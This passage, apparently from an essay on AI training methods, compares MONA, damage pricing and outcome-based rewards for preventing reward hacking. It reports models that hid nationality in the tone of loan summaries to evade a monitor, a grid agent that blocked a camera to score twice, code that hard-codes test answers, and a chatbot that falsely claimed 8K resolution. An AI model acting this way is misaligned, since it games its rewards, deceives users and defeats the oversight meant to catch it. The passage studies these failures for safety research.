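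In the second task, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided from the summary whether to grant the loan. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a decision that matched and −1 for one that didn't, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model scored higher than this with ordinary training. It had learned to describe the same facts more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and a monitor that looked for references to nationality almost never detected this. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality did not change its decisions.

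In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them. The ordinary model still hid the information in the tone, so the monitor's penalty didn't cause the hiding. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The third task is a small grid in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the released data that ordinary training produced an agent that blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

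The results are clear, but the two language-model tasks have only two steps each, and the grid is tiny. The approval on the grid also came from a policy that already behaved as intended, and a real overseer wouldn't have such a policy. None of the tasks involves damage that builds up over hundreds of episodes.

### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

MONA nearly always gives up some measured reward. In the loan task, that reward came only from discrimination, so nothing of value was lost. In other tasks, the agent may miss a good strategy because the overseer doesn't understand it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant, and an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for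 current systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct reward hacking in them.

A trainer can recover some performance by letting the agent optimise several steps ahead, but this also makes reward hacking more likely. On the grid, the less accurate the approval was, the further ahead the agent had to look to do the task well.

MONA also doesn't address tricks that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that just returns the expected answer to each test. The model still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. A short-sighted agent can also end up carrying out a harmful plan if each step happens to be rewarding.

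The method stops working if the approval depends on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, and used the result as the approval. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality affected the decisions again. The researchers warn that a prediction market could cause the same problem. If traders noticed the hidden signal, they would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why.

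Heath tested a more practical source of approval on the grid, using models trained to recognise intended behaviour and hacking. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to cheat. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. Longer training could restore the intended behaviour or bring back the cheating.

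### A damage price as a kind of approval

A penalty for damage works much like MONA's approval if each episode counts as one step. It gives the agent a reason to run the machine gently without rewarding it for what happens in later episodes. A trainer could also move the agent to a different machine after every episode, as in context swapping. The agent would then gain nothing from influencing later episodes but would still be penalized for the wear it caused.

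A damage penalty protects only against harm that someone has foreseen and measured. An agent penalized only for deep battery cycles has no reason to avoid heat, which also ages the battery. Nobody would have thought to penalize a script that stops after 130 phone contacts. The agent can still exploit mistakes in the damage measure within an episode.

### The case for learning from outcomes

Later results can reveal damage that nobody thought to measure, such as the phone agent's unreliable script. They can also expose a faulty damage model, like the one that made Patankar and Ray's rocket controllers look protective.

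People's predictions also fail when the agent can influence them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see all of a product's features. Training on ratings given right after the conversation taught one chatbot to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. The researchers trained another chatbot on ratings given after a simulation of what the shopper bought and whether it met their needs. A language model provided the ratings in training, but 200 people took part in the final test.

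| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of their choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots about equally, so these ratings didn't help to tell good advice from bad. MONA would not fix this, because a chatbot can mislead a shopper in one step.

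Simulated outcomes helped in the shopping task but brought back the reward hacking in the loan task. One likely reason is that the shopping simulation checked whether the product met the buyer's needs, which was what mattered, while the loan reward checked whether the decision matched biased data. So rewarding later outcomes seems safest when the outcome is what people care about and the agent can't easily fake it. A broken tool usually meets both conditions better than a test the agent can edit or a rating from someone it has influenced.

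### The case for relying on foresight

The main argument for pricing damage in advance, rather than teaching agents to care about later episodes, is that mistakes in the price are easier to correct. If the price leaves out a kind of harm, people can notice it and add it. If an agent has learned to raise later scores by influencing its tests or overseers, the evidence people would use to notice the problem becomes unreliable. The loan monitor found almost nothing while nationality was affecting the decisions. The argument is weaker for damage that nobody can undo, such as wear on a satellite's battery, because correcting the price afterwards doesn't repair it.

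The benefit of outcome credit is also uncertain. In Seq-RL, the closest test, most of the improvement came from practice with long histories, which a trainer can provide without rewarding later results.

Engineers who set the damage price by foresight can still examine broken machines between training runs and revise the price, as long as they understand why each change is needed. If they instead keep whichever price leads to the best later scores, they have built another outer loop.

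Another option is to let the agent learn from outcomes in a form people can read. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) raised a language model's reward by rewriting its instructions instead of changing its weights. In tasks with exploitable rewards, the new instructions described the reward hacking in plain language. Deleting those descriptions made the model behave better and kept its legitimate gains. For slow damage, a person could keep a useful instruction, such as to check that a script has fetched every contact, and delete a harmful one, such as to write easier tests. This would work only if the instructions stay short enough to read and the harmful ones are recognisable.
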